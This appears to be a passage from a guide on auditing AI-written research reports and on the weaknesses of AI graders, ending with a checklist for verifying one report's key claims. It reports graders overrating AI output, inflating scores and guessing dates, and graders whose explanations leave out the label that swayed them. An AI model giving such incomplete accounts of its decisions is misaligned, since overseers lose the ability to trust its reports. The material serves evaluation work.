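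In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but an AI grader ranked them far below GPT-5.2's. The grader agreed moderately with the experts about whether a review covered the expected papers, but it was poor at judging whether the evidence supported the claims. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI graders favoured answers labelled as recent or as written by an expert, and their explanations rarely mentioned the label. An auditor should therefore hide from the grader which product wrote a report, and shouldn't treat the grader's explanation as a full account of its decision.

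Graders can be too generous as well. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), a grader gave 30 references an average of 4.02 out of 5, while 11 doctoral students gave them 3.38. The scores differed most on how up to date the references were. Some references had no clear date, so the grader inferred one from the text and its own training. Allowing the answer "not stated" would make such guesses less likely.

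People disagree too. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts judging each pair. An AI grader agreed with 68% of their individual judgements, more often than two experts agreed with each other. The sample is small, and the experts judged overall quality rather than sources. Still, one reader's disagreement with a grader doesn't prove the grader wrong, so two people should mark the test cases separately, then discuss any differences.

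An AI grader, like a model that appraises a study, is most useful for narrow questions, such as "Does the report warn that this paper is retracted? Quote the warning." Before relying on the grader, the auditor should test it on about 100 examples that people have marked, half of which contain a fault, and count its misses and false alarms.

People should read the sources when a serious decision depends on the answer, when the question is whether a study's methods justify its claim, and when the grader's verdict conflicts with a lookup. They should also read a random sample of the reports that passed, since human testers were the ones who noticed that Anthropic's agent preferred content farms.

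### Accepting or rejecting a report

Someone with a single report can't run an audit, but can still check the few claims on which the conclusion depends:

1. Open the source for each of these claims and find the relevant passage. Reject the conclusion if the source doesn't support it.
2. Look up every cited paper in Crossref and, for medical questions, in PubMed. Reject the conclusion if it needs a retracted paper whose findings are in doubt.
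3. Find out who publishes each web page and what they sell. Ask for another source if the publisher would profit from the claim or if you can't identify the publisher.
4. Check whether the main study had a fair comparison group and enough participants. If it didn't, accept the finding only as tentative.
5. Trace sources that agree back to their origin, and count copies of the same press release or study once.
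6. Search for the opposite conclusion. Send the report back if it ignores a good study that disagrees.
7. Accept the report if these claims pass and its wording is no more certain than the evidence allows.
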